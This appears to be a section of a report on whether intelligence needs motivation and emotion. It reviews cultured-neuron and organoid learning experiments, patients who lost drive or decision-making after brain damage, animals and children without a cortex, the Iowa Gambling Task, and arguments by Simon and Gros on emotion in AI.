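The title of the DishBrain paper claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and 30 neuroscientists objected. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, write that many scientists reacted negatively, while media coverage was favourable. Judging by the reply, they thought the paper used terms like "sentience" without support, oversold its results and neglected earlier work on training cultured neurons. They also worried that misunderstandings would distort ethical debates.

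Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, answered that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, defined in the original paper as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They denied seeking publicity, acknowledged that their introduction had left out some earlier studies, and suggested that papers in the field should include glossaries.

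Such a broad definition makes the claim easier to defend but less interesting. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* notes that other writers use "sentience" for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Rally length could not show that a culture has such experiences. The data on learning would be the same under either definition. Whether the cultures had something like a motive is a separate question that depends on what the feedback did to them.

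### Organoids that balance a pole

Robbins and colleagues used mouse cortical organoids, which are small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown from stem cells. The task was to balance a virtual pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They released a preprint in December 2024, and *Cell Reports* published the study in 2026.

They first stimulated individual neurons to find out which ones affected which others. Then they picked two neurons to stimulate at a rate that represented the pole's angle, and two more whose firing pushed the cart. Each attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. If an organoid's last five attempts were on average shorter than its last 20, the software briefly stimulated some neurons from another set, called "training" neurons. If the organoid was improving, the software didn't stimulate the training neurons.

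The organoids went through three kinds of 15-minute cycle, with rests of 45 minutes in between. In some cycles there was no training stimulation, in others the software chose the training neurons at random, and in the "adaptive" cycles it chose a pair by reinforcement learning. It kept a value for each pair, raising it when the pole stayed up longer after stimulation of that pair and lowering it when performance fell. In some later experiments, every cycle was adaptive. To count as proficient, a cycle had to meet a threshold of about 20 seconds of balancing, which the researchers set from the top 1% of results from the best random controller. These are the preprint's results:

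| Training | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other kinds | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives the published version's figures as 4.5% for random training and 46% for adaptive training. If these figures come from the same conditions as the preprint's, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing the right neurons, because the higher-scoring organoids also had adaptive training without interruption. The alternating experiments are a fairer test, and the gain there, from about 4% to 23%, is still large (p = 0.001). The researchers also switched to other input and output neurons if an organoid never balanced the pole for ten seconds in its first cycle, so part of the success came from their choice of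 circuit.

AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) reports that two drugs, NBQX and APV, eliminated the learning. Both block receptors for glutamate, the main chemical that excites cortical neurons. This confirms that the organoids needed working connections, but we would expect the same result even if they had learned nothing, because without glutamate signals the input neurons could hardly influence the output neurons.

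After a 45-minute rest, the organoids performed no better than they had at the start. David Haussler, one of the researchers, suggests that lasting improvement may require organoids with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn. Other tissue can apparently retain changes for longer. In 2025, Laird, Schenke and colleagues reported both short-term and long-term changes in the connections of human neural organoids, specific to the input they received. But they were studying the building blocks of memory, and changes in connections don't amount to remembering a skill. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) doesn't test whether learning lasts, because it describes its experiment as a study of encoding and decoding, without the feedback that a test of learning would need.

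### Whether the feedback is a reward

The neuroscientist Keith Hengen, who was not involved in the organoid study, said the tissue had "no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain, no goals to pursue". He concluded that the capacity for adaptive computation belongs to cortical tissue itself. He seems right about the tissue, but the experiment as a whole had a goal, since the software measured how long the pole stayed up and treated longer as better.

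Like a reward, the feedback in both experiments depended on the outcome and changed later behaviour, but it is unclear whether the outcome was good or bad for the neurons. One way to find out would be to reverse DishBrain's feedback, giving the predictable burst after a miss and the noise after a hit. The theory behind DishBrain implies that the cultures would then learn to miss. If they did, the burst would work like a food pellet. The neurons would have a built-in tendency to repeat whatever brought it, and the experimenters would have used that tendency to get good play in the original experiment. A commentary by The NESS (2022) describes that experiment similarly, saying that predictable stimulation reinforced random firing that happened to be in the right direction.

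A programmer could make the swap for the organoids by changing a sign, so that the software raised a pair's value whenever the pole fell sooner. This would presumably train the organoids to drop the pole. But the training pulses don't look like a reward for the organoid, which got them only after doing badly. Stimulating the same neurons could also improve its performance at one time and worsen it at another. The simulated neurons in *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons* learn a harder version of the task, and they receive a reward proportional to the height of the pole's tip. In the organoid experiment, only the software receives the score, which it uses to learn how to change the tissue.

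Such training can work even if the tissue has no preferences. If stimulation after failure disturbs the connections and success leaves them undisturbed, a network will keep changing until it happens to do well, and then stay roughly as it is. Random stimulation produced a small improvement over none (p = 0.031), as this explanation predicts. Earlier researchers had trained cultures by switching off the stimulation once the neurons produced the desired response. The same process could account for some of DishBrain's improvement, since the noise after a miss lasted 40 times as long as the burst after a hit.

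So cortical tissue can change its connections in useful ways without subcortical neuromodulators, which gives some support to Hawkins's view. The neurons also didn't need a drive to start acting, because cultured neurons fire spontaneously and the software treated their firing as movement. But the researchers decided what the tissue would learn about and which outcomes counted as success. It's also unclear how much of a world model the tissue formed. A network could learn to push the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning by reacting to the pole's angle, without predicting what the pole will do next.

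These results may not carry over to an adult brain. The neurons in the dish came from embryos or stem cells, and young tissue may change easily without the neuromodulators that an adult cortex seems to need. A good next experiment would be to grow cortical organoids with a source of acetylcholine or dopamine. If these organoids could still balance the pole after 45 minutes of rest, that would suggest neuromodulators help the cortex keep what it learns, even when it can learn without them.

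## Patients who stop acting unprompted, and animals without a cortex

The cultured neurons that played Pong and balanced a pole fired without prompting, but in a whole person an active cortex isn't enough to produce action. Some people with damage deep in the brain sit still for hours unless someone speaks to them, although they can still reason and remember. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia or athymhormia. Conversely, rats that lose their cortex at birth still play, and children born with almost no cortex smile and have favourite toys.

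### An empty mind that can answer questions

*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who had survived toxic damage to the brain. They had little or no trouble moving and their intellect was normal, but they did very little unless someone stimulated them. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, mainly in the globus pallidus, which carries much of the basal ganglia's output to the rest of the brain.

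*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) reviews these and similar cases. Laplane's first patient fell ill after a wasp sting. He did nothing all day, didn't seem to suffer from it, and reported an empty mind. Another French group described a 19-year-old woman who had been poisoned by carbon monoxide. Her parents left her on a bench in their village one morning to rest, and found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed put when the shade of her umbrella moved. She could presumably have predicted that the shade would move, but neither that knowledge nor the heat on her skin made her follow it.

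The patients' brains could sometimes still start mental activity unprompted, even if it had no use. One of Laplane's patients felt compelled to count until reaching a multiple of nine. Habib regards such compulsions as not essential to the syndrome.

Habib and a colleague examined a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and also enjoyed gardening and good food. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. A scan showed that small strokes on both sides of his brain had damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. His cortex had not shrunk. His memory was intact, his concentration normal and his general intellectual level high. During more than seven years of follow-up, he would sit silently opposite the neurologist until the first question, then answer it appropriately but briefly. Whenever the neurologist asked what he had been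 thinking about in the meantime, he said he had been thinking of nothing.

The professor did badly on one test, the Wisconsin card sorting test. The patient sorts cards by colour, shape or number, but has to guess the rule because the tester says only whether each choice is right. After 50 attempts, the professor had not found the first rule. Damage to the caudate could cause this by disturbing its connections with the frontal lobes. But the test also takes more initiative than answering a question does, so his poor result may be partly another sign of his lack of drive.

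The professor had no appetite and told the neurologist that he ate only "by principle". Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer with similar damage, never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. He resembled the mice without dopamine that starve next to their food. The professor's habits and sense of duty seem to have partly made up for his lack of hunger, but he had had sixty years to acquire them.

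### Squeezing for money

The police officer also ate dishes he used to dislike as readily as the ones he used to like, which suggests that outcomes had lost their value for him. Alternatively, such patients might still value outcomes without acting on that value. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tried to separate these possibilities using a hand grip that measured force. In one task, they told 13 patients with auto-activation deficit how hard to squeeze. In the other, the patients could win money by squeezing, and the sum at stake varied. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and roughly indicates emotional response.

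The patients followed the instructions as well as 13 people with Parkinson's disease did. Their skin also responded similarly to the money, so their bodies apparently still registered its value. But unlike the people with Parkinson's disease, they did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake.

This fits a theory by the neurologists Levy and Dubois, described in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, that the damage spares the emotional processing of a situation but weakens the link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it. Habib also describes the disorder as a failure to convert emotional experience into action, although his patients seemed emotionally flat too. In healthy people, the link works even without awareness. *How the brain translates money into force* (2007) found that people squeeze harder for larger sums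 even when they can't report how much is at stake.

Schmidt and colleagues' grip experiment may have missed much of what was wrong with the patients, because it measured how hard they squeezed when asked to, and their most obvious problem is getting started. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* found that money made people both start squeezing sooner and squeeze harder. However, how soon they started and how hard they squeezed were only weakly correlated from trial to trial, and were related to activity in different circuits.

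### A patient who recovered his response to reward

Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes in the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides. He used to be outgoing but had become reserved. He had lost his job and hadn't got round to claiming unemployment benefit. After moving flat, he left his music system unassembled because he "couldn't be bothered". His IQ was in the normal range, and three scales showed no depression. On a measure of lost initiative and interest he scored 8 out of 12, where anything above 4 is abnormal.

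In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and had to look at a target once it was green. The sooner he looked, the more money he won:

reward in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)

Here t is the time in milliseconds since the light turned green. People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement. Someone who waits for the green light and looks after 280 milliseconds wins about 9p, while someone who guesses when the light will change and looks 63 milliseconds after it does wins about 80p. Looking before the light changes costs 10p.

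Healthy volunteers took this gamble on 42% of trials, and more often as the session went on. About half of their early eye movements came too early. KD gambled on only 8% of trials, with no increase over the session. He won 14p per trial, compared with an average of 18p for the volunteers.

KD might simply have been avoiding the fine, but there were no fines in a second test. Targets appeared on the left or right, and only one side paid, with the paying side changing every 10 to 14 trials. These are the average times, in milliseconds, that people took to start looking at the target:

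| Person and treatment | Paying side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 | 219 |
| KD, untreated | 235 | 236 |
| KD, an hour after his first dose of levodopa | 211 | 238 |
| KD, after 12 weeks on levodopa | 206 | 242 |
| KD, on ropinirole | 183 | 208 |

A single dose of levodopa (L-dopa) made KD respond to the reward within the first 40 trials. After four weeks without the drug, the difference between the two sides was no longer significant. On ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, he talked more spontaneously and found a job, and his apathy score fell to 4.

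KD is only one patient, and because Adam and colleagues gave placebos only to healthy volunteers, his expectations may have contributed to his improvement. But natural recovery or practice would not explain why his response to reward disappeared when he stopped taking levodopa. A scan suggested that his dopamine supply was intact, so the drug probably compensated for damage elsewhere in the circuit, whereas in the mutant mice it replaces missing dopamine.

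### What a question supplies

An examiner's question gives one of these patients a topic, a reason to think about it, and an indication of what would count as an answer. In a healthy person, motivation usually provides much of this. The doctors who described the woman on the bench noticed that their patients also tended to stop what they were doing unless someone kept encouraging them. So outside prompting can sustain an action as well as start it, much as a user's requests keep a language model working. But Habib notes that some patients fail to respond properly even when prompted.

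The patients resemble the neocortex in Hawkins's tiger story, but with the old brain inactive. If asked which way to go, the professor could presumably have compared the river with the open field, but he would not have raised the question himself. This supports Hawkins's view that the cortex can hold knowledge without motivation. But these patients lost spontaneous thought as well as spontaneous action, which shows how much that knowledge depends on something to put it to use. If intelligence includes noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out, they had lost much of it.

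Having a goal may not be enough to make someone act. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. An engineer who gave a machine a goal would therefore also need to give it a way to start working on that goal and keep at it.

### How intact the patients' cortex was

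Laplane thought that damage to the basal ganglia deprived the frontal cortex of activation. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later studied eight patients and measured brain metabolism in seven of them. All seven had reduced metabolism in the prefrontal cortex relative to other parts of the brain. Two of the eight also had general shrinkage of the brain. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that problems with planning and control often accompany the syndrome, though not in every patient, so the usual description of an intact intellect without drive is somewhat oversimplified.

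Habib thinks the damage interrupts a loop that runs from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, through the lower striatum, the globus pallidus and the thalamus, and back to the cingulate cortex. The police officer he described had reduced blood flow in the basal ganglia but no significant change in the cortex. Another man, a travelling salesman, lost his drive after two small strokes in the thalamus. His case is especially useful because his memory and abstract reasoning also suffered at first, but recovered over the next 12 months while his inertia remained.

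The loop includes cortex, so drive depends on cortex as well as subcortical structures. One of Habib's patients had a stroke in the right caudate but became inert only several years later, when a second stroke damaged the white matter of the left frontal lobe. This suggests that people lose drive only when the loop is damaged on both sides of the brain, though not necessarily at the same point.

Such cases are rare, and the site of a lesion doesn't reliably predict its effect. Bhatia and Marsden's review of published cases, *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994), found abulia, a general loss of initiative, in 28% of patients with caudate lesions but only 10% of those with lesions of the lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus.

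### Rats that play without a cortex

Young rats play by wrestling, and researchers often measure this by counting pins, in which one rat holds another on its back. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex of newborn rats and watched them play as juveniles. Pairs of these rats pinned each other about half as often as normal pairs, and for less time. But they moved as vigorously during play as normal rats and invited each other to play as much. When a rat without a cortex played with a normal one, the two pinned each other equally often.

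The researchers conclude that the rats still wanted to play, and suggest that clumsiness and a weaker sense of touch reduced the pinning. Removing only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, reduced pinning by 65%. Small lesions below the cortex can have effects of a similar size. Siviy and Panksepp, in *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, found that damaging one area of the thalamus reduced pinning by 33% and damaging another reduced it by 73%. These percentages are only roughly comparable, since removing the parietal cortex alone seems to have reduced pinning more than removing the whole cortex.

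The cortex still affects how rats play. According to *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain* (Pellis, Pellis and Bell, 2010), subcortical mechanisms provide the motivation and the basic behaviour, while the cortex adjusts play to the rat's age and situation. Playing then changes the development of other cortical areas and seems to improve the rat's social skills. In this case, a drive from outside the cortex helps determine what the cortex learns from. A rat with no urge to play could therefore learn less about other rats, even with a healthy cortex.

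*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews evidence that rats without a cortex can also swim, groom, eat, defend themselves and mate. A casual visitor to the laboratory would not notice anything wrong with them. Females that lost their cortex at birth can raise pups.

### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, for example to a stroke, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives, and patches of cortex may remain. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, credits a 1999 study by Alan Shewmon and colleagues with first documenting what these children can do at home. The children in the study interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering, although doctors have often assumed that children with the condition are unaware of their surroundings.

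Merker read more than 26,000 messages from an online group for their parents and carers, and spent a week with five of the families. He saw children smile, laugh, cry and respond differently to familiar people. They preferred particular toys or tunes, and some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressed switches to start a favourite toy. In Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, 108 caregivers completed a survey, though not all of them answered every question:

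| What the caregiver reported about the child | Yes |
|---|---|
| Smiles | 89% |
| Recognises certain voices | 88% |
| Responds selectively to his or her own name | 66% |
| Has a favourite activity | 61% |
| Expects events such as a regular television programme | 37% |
| Understands any specific words | 34% |
| Activates switches purposefully | 31% |
| Can make choices | 27% |
| Uses any words meaningfully | 14% |

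The families volunteered through support groups, and parents may see more intention in a child's movements than a stranger would. Some parents were answering from memory, because 29 of the children had died. But most of these children have severe motor disabilities and many see poorly, so the low figures for choices and switches may underestimate what they have learned.

The remaining patches of cortex are unlikely to explain these abilities. The children generally hear much better than they see, even though part of the visual cortex often survives and the auditory cortex rarely does. In the survey, 93% of caregivers said that the child could hear, while 31% gave an unqualified yes when asked whether the child could see. Merker also cites a 1926 description of a girl who smiled, although a later examination found no brain tissue above the thalamus.

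Ralf-Peter Behrendt, in a commentary on Merker's paper, objects that the children's signs of pleasure may be automatic responses to suitable stimuli, without any conscious experience. Piccinini, in *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, accepts that the children express emotions and preferences, but thinks it is hard to tell whether they feel anything, because they can't report it. These doubts matter less if the question is whether the children evaluate things, regardless of what they feel. A smile at a familiar voice could be automatic, but it is harder to explain a learned action that way, such as pressing a switch for a favourite toy. Disconnecting the toy and checking whether the child stops pressing would test this.

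### What can be learned without a cortex

The evidence from switches and familiar voices suggests that children can learn simple associations with little or no cortex. The animal evidence is firmer, because surgeons can remove the cortex deliberately. Merker reports that rats without a cortex did as well as normal rats on several learning tests. Cats that had lost their cortex in infancy could learn to tell visual cues apart and use them to choose which way to turn in a T-shaped maze.

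Language seems to depend on the cortex much more. Two thirds of the caregivers said the child understood no specific words, and motor disability alone wouldn't explain that. Some kinds of prediction also need the cortex, at least in adults. Another commentary on Merker's paper describes an experiment by Barceló and Knight on people with damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex. Unexpected images sometimes signalled that a target was about to appear. The patients learned this when the images appeared on the side of their vision that the healthy hemisphere processes, but not when they appeared on the other side.

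Hawkins could point out that animals without a cortex keep only a modest ability to learn and largely lack the abilities most people associate with intelligence. That seems right, and it means that drive without a cortex doesn't produce much intelligence. But these animals also show that a system outside the neocortex can act, evaluate and learn simple consequences on its own.

Neuropsychologists would call this a double dissociation, because the professor lost his drive but kept his intellect, while the rats lost much of what the cortex adds but kept their drive. This is good evidence that drive and intellect depend on partly different mechanisms. It is less clear that either could develop properly without the other. The professor gained his knowledge through decades of reading and teaching, which he had pursued with unusual energy. His test results show that he could still use this knowledge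 without drive when asked, but not that he could have acquired it without drive.

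## Patients who reason well and choose badly

The professor who lost his drive seldom began anything, so he had few chances to choose badly. Other people with brain damage do start new jobs, businesses and marriages, but choose them so poorly that they ruin their lives. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes one such patient, whom he calls Elliot, and uses the case to argue that good reasoning depends on emotion.

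### Elliot

Elliot had a benign tumour the size of a small orange, which pressed on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the brain tissue it had damaged. He lost more tissue on the right, but the loss on both sides included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. His basal ganglia and thalamus, where damage can take away a person's drive, were intact.

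After the operation, Elliot needed prompting to get ready for work, but he had more trouble once he was there. When sorting a client's papers, he might spend the rest of the day reading one of them carefully, or an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him, as did later ones. Despite his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried briefly and divorced again.

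Elliot's IQ was in the superior range, although Damasio had expected tests to reveal some subtle intellectual fault. Elliot completed six categories of the Wisconsin card sorting test in 70 attempts, while the professor had failed to find even the first rule in 50. Elliot could also use scattered facts to make sensible estimates of things like the number of giraffes in New York City.

The researchers then tested whether he still understood social situations. They asked him how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot might avoid a quarrel, and what might happen if a bank teller handed a customer too much money. They also showed him cartoons and asked what was likely to happen next. He did at least as well as the comparison group, so he could still predict what people's actions would lead to. But these tasks mostly didn't require him to choose anything. At the end of one session, after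 listing many workable options, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio was slow to notice that Elliot's emotions had changed, because Elliot was calm and pleasant. He described the ruin of his life as if it had happened to someone else, and hours of repetitive questions never seemed to irritate him. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said that subjects that used to affect him strongly no longer did. Damasio began to suspect that Elliot couldn't choose because none of his options felt better or worse than the others.

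In another story from the book, Damasio offered a patient two dates for his next appointment, and for almost half an hour the man listed reasons for and against each, including the possible weather. When the researchers finally told him to take the second date, he agreed at once. The day before, the same man had driven calmly over a patch of ice where another driver had panicked, braked and gone into a ditch. His lack of emotion had helped him on the ice, but it made it hard for him to settle a minor question like the date of an appointment.

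### Gut feelings as a filter

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a man loses money on a risky investment and feels sick about it. His brain stores a link between that kind of investment, the loss, and the state his body was in. When someone later offers him a similar investment, he briefly imagines losing his money again. This thought reactivates part of the old bodily state, giving him an unpleasant feeling in his stomach. The feeling draws his attention to the danger, and he may turn down the offer before he has calculated anything.

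The feeling "marks" the predicted outcome as bad. Markers can also be positive, and Damasio thinks these explain willpower. In his view, medical students put up with years of hard work because the thought of the result feels good enough to outweigh the present discomfort.

Reasoning then has fewer options to compare. Comparing each of ten options with every other takes 45 comparisons, but if bad feelings immediately eliminate seven options, only three comparisons remain. Damasio claims that markers probably make the decision faster and more accurate, not that they complete it. He also thinks they help keep attention on what matters, which could explain why Elliot drifted from sorting papers to reading them.

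The mechanism needs prediction as well as emotion. A person who can't foresee losing money can't feel bad about the prospect, so a marker adds a value to what a world model predicts but can't replace the model.

Damasio also divides the brain differently from Hawkins. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is part of the neocortex, and Damasio proposes that it links situations to bodily states, using signals from the amygdala, hypothalamus and brainstem that carry the body's inborn preferences. If he is right, an engineer who copied the whole neocortex would also copy some of the machinery for valuing things, but that machinery probably wouldn't work properly without signals from the other three regions.

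### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a laboratory test of such decisions in 1994, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. As *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* explains, players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a loss. The payoffs below, in dollars, follow the original design as *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives it, with running totals added:

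| Deck | Win per card | Losses in the first ten cards | Total after 4 | After 8 | After 9 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150, 300, 200, 250 and 350 | 250 | 150 | 0 | −250 |
| B | 100 | 1,250 on the ninth card | 400 | 800 | −350 | −250 |
| C | 50 | 50 on each of five cards | 150 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| D | 50 | 250 on the tenth card | 200 | 400 | 450 | 250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D but lose money overall. Over 100 draws, a player who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the original stake, while one who drew only from C and D would win $2,500.

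Healthy players gradually moved from the bad decks to the good ones, while patients with ventromedial damage continued to prefer the bad decks. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues also measured skin conductance. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients did not. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a review of research on the task, reports that the patients' skin did respond after they won or lost money.

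The somatic marker hypothesis predicts this. Repeated losses attach a bad feeling to decks A and B, and in healthy players this feeling returns when they reach for those decks. Bechara and Damasio later proposed that the ventromedial cortex is necessary for emotional responses to anticipated events but not to immediate ones.

But the sweating has other possible explanations. A player who has worked out that deck B is dangerous might sweat because of that knowledge. The bad decks also involve larger sums. A card from deck B can cost $1,250, while the worst card in deck D costs $250, so the skin may respond to the size of the risk, whether or not the deck is a good choice.

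### Objections to the card game

Bechara and colleagues assumed that players couldn't consciously keep track of what each deck yields and so had to rely on something other than deliberate calculation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed this in 2004, finding that players know more about the decks than Bechara's team had assumed. Even without exact figures, a player who remembers once losing $1,250 on deck B has a good reason to avoid it. If players know which decks are bad, their choices can be explained without an unconscious bodily signal.

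Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it never excluded conscious knowledge. On their view, emotion comes first and helps the knowledge develop. This reply is coherent, but the theory then depends on emotion coming first, and researchers can't determine the order from a player's sweating and card choices alone.

In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah raised a different problem. As the running totals in the table show, deck B is the best deck for the first eight cards, and even deck A is ahead of C after four. A player who learns from the early cards will therefore come to prefer the bad decks and later have to unlearn that preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards, the patients did less badly. This suggests that much of their trouble was with reversal learning, the ability to change a choice that was once rewarded but no longer is.

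Other experiments support this explanation, but it doesn't account for every result. Schneider and Koenigs cite studies in which patients with ventromedial damage were slow to adjust when the values of two options switched. Tsuchida and colleagues found that, even before any switch, such patients were also worse at learning which of two decks won more often.

A third objection is that people who get little feedback from their bodies can still do the gambling task, as Heims and colleagues found in 2004. If gut feelings had to travel from the gut to the brain, these people should have chosen like Damasio's patients. But Damasio had already allowed for an "as-if" loop, in which the brain produces the effect of a bodily state without changing the body. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research, the hypothesis is that markers usually bypass the body.

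This answers the objection but makes the somatic marker hypothesis less distinctive. If somatic markers don't need signals from the body, they are stored evaluations that the brain attaches to predicted outcomes, which are hard to distinguish from learned values. The hypothesis also becomes similar to theories that treat emotion as the brain's prediction of bodily states.

Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, sometimes do badly on the gambling task too, perhaps because they have trouble with planning and control in general. But in a study of 344 people, poor results on the task were most strongly associated with ventromedial damage, while poor planning and control was associated with damage in other areas. So the task seems to measure something that depends on the region Elliot lost.

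### What the patients lost

Simpler tests suggest that patients with ventromedial damage lack a stable sense of what things are worth. A person who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should also prefer apples to plums, but these patients break this pattern more often than other people. In a 2017 study by Reber and colleagues, they went on choosing a food after eating their fill of it. The rats whose orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala had been disconnected made much the same mistake with their levers. The problem may be specific to valuing things rather than actions, because in one experiment such patients could learn which of two hand movements brought better rewards but not which of two decks did.

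Whether the patients can still predict well is less certain. Elliot had no trouble thinking of options or consequences, but other patients with similar damage have produced fewer workable solutions to problems such as finding an apartment or dealing with an angry friend at a party. When Fellows and Farah asked such patients to imagine events in their own future, the patients described events closer to the present than healthy people did. People who rarely think far ahead may choose badly partly because they don't consider later consequences. The group as a whole is therefore weaker evidence than Elliot that people can predict well and still choose badly.

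The evidence on emotion is also mixed. Damasio writes that all 12 of his patients with damage like Elliot's had both flat emotions and poor judgment. But Gillihan and colleagues found in 2011 that patients with ventromedial damage responded normally when researchers tried to change their mood, and had more negative feelings overall than other people. Studies of regret also disagree, possibly because the damage in some of them extended into neighbouring cortex. In eight studies for which Schneider and Koenigs illustrate the patients' lesions, the groups had only five to ten patients with ventromedial damage.

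The hypothesis is that flat emotion causes the bad decisions, but even if the two always occurred together, a single injury could have caused both separately. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that a person can understand a situation well enough to pass every test of reasoning and still be unable to choose well, because choosing also depends on learned values that the damage has disturbed. In ordinary life, emotion may be how people experience those values, but the gambling task doesn't show that a bodily feeling has to convey them.

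### Too little time to think

The man with the appointment book reasoned correctly about each date but didn't recognise that the question wasn't worth half an hour. Suppose the better date was worth $1 more to him than the other, and another ten minutes of thought would raise his chance of picking it from 50% to 70%. Those ten minutes would gain him 20 cents on average. If he valued the ten minutes at more than that, he should have tossed a coin.

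Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1967 that any intelligence with limited time faces this kind of problem. It can't attend to everything at once, so it needs something that can rank its concerns and interrupt what it is doing. In people, emotion does this. For example, someone absorbed in a crossword who smells smoke stops immediately, without first deliberating about whether a fire is more important.

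In *Emotional control*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2011) makes the stronger claim that an advanced intelligence has to decide what to pursue with limited information, time and computing power, and that brains use emotional control to find an approximate answer in real time. He means control by neuromodulators, which can make an animal curious and easily distracted, for example, or focused on one task. Animals also prefer an emotion to be at a certain level, so an angry person tries things that might reduce the anger and gets an internal reward when one works.

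Gros considers two alternatives to emotion and rejects both. One is a collection of specialised programs with a layer on top that selects the right program for each task. He calls this layer a "placebo", because people would still have to supply the tasks. The other is a system that tries to maximise a single formula for how good a whole life would be. He thinks no computer could calculate the consequences far enough ahead. He also points out that people's aims change with the situation. A parent may play chess to win against a rival, but try to lose to a young child without making it obvious.

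The argument from limited time convincingly shows that there is a problem, but not that only emotion can solve it. An ordinary computer constantly interrupts one task for a more urgent one, and nobody thinks it has feelings. An engineer could give a household robot a rule to respond to smoke before dusting. A one-minute time limit would have solved the problem with the appointment.

A plain scheduler like this works as long as the engineer has foreseen what might happen. A minute is far more than anyone needs to choose between two identical pens, but deciding whether to have an operation should take much longer. To set a sensible time limit, the scheduler has to estimate how much is at stake, even in situations the engineer didn't foresee.

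A learned value function could provide that estimate. As in the example of the monkey and the juice, it learns rough forecasts from experience, so it doesn't need to calculate the whole future each time. This weakens Gros's case against maximising a single quantity. If exact calculation is impossible, an intelligence needs quick, approximate evaluations, but these don't have to be emotions.

Gros's own later proposal illustrates the point. Gros (2021), in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, describes a program that chooses which game to play next. After each game, it classifies the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game in which the program always had more than a 70% chance of winning might count as boring, for instance, and one in which it nearly lost as challenging. The program also has a "character", a target for how often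 it should have each kind of experience. It chooses its activities so that its overall experience comes as close as possible to this target:

E = q₁E₁ + q₂E₂ + …

Here q₁ is how often it chooses the first activity, and E₁ lists how often that activity turns out to be satisfying, challenging or boring. Suppose the target is 50% satisfying, 30% challenging and 20% boring:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
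|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Chess | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Half of each | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Playing each game half the time matches the target exactly. If a run of weak opponents makes 60% of recent games boring, the program can correct this by choosing a less boring game next. The same categories apply to activities the programmer hadn't thought of, such as joining a chat room, if the program has some way to classify them.

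This is an elegant way to divide time between activities, though Gros calls the design rudimentary and reports no test of it. The program has no body, and it evaluates a game only after finishing it, so it lacks the ability to interrupt that Simon considered essential. Under this report's definition, the program doesn't have emotions; it schedules activities to meet a quota for boredom. The programmer also chose that quota, so the program's preferences came from outside, as the tasks did in the design Gros rejected.

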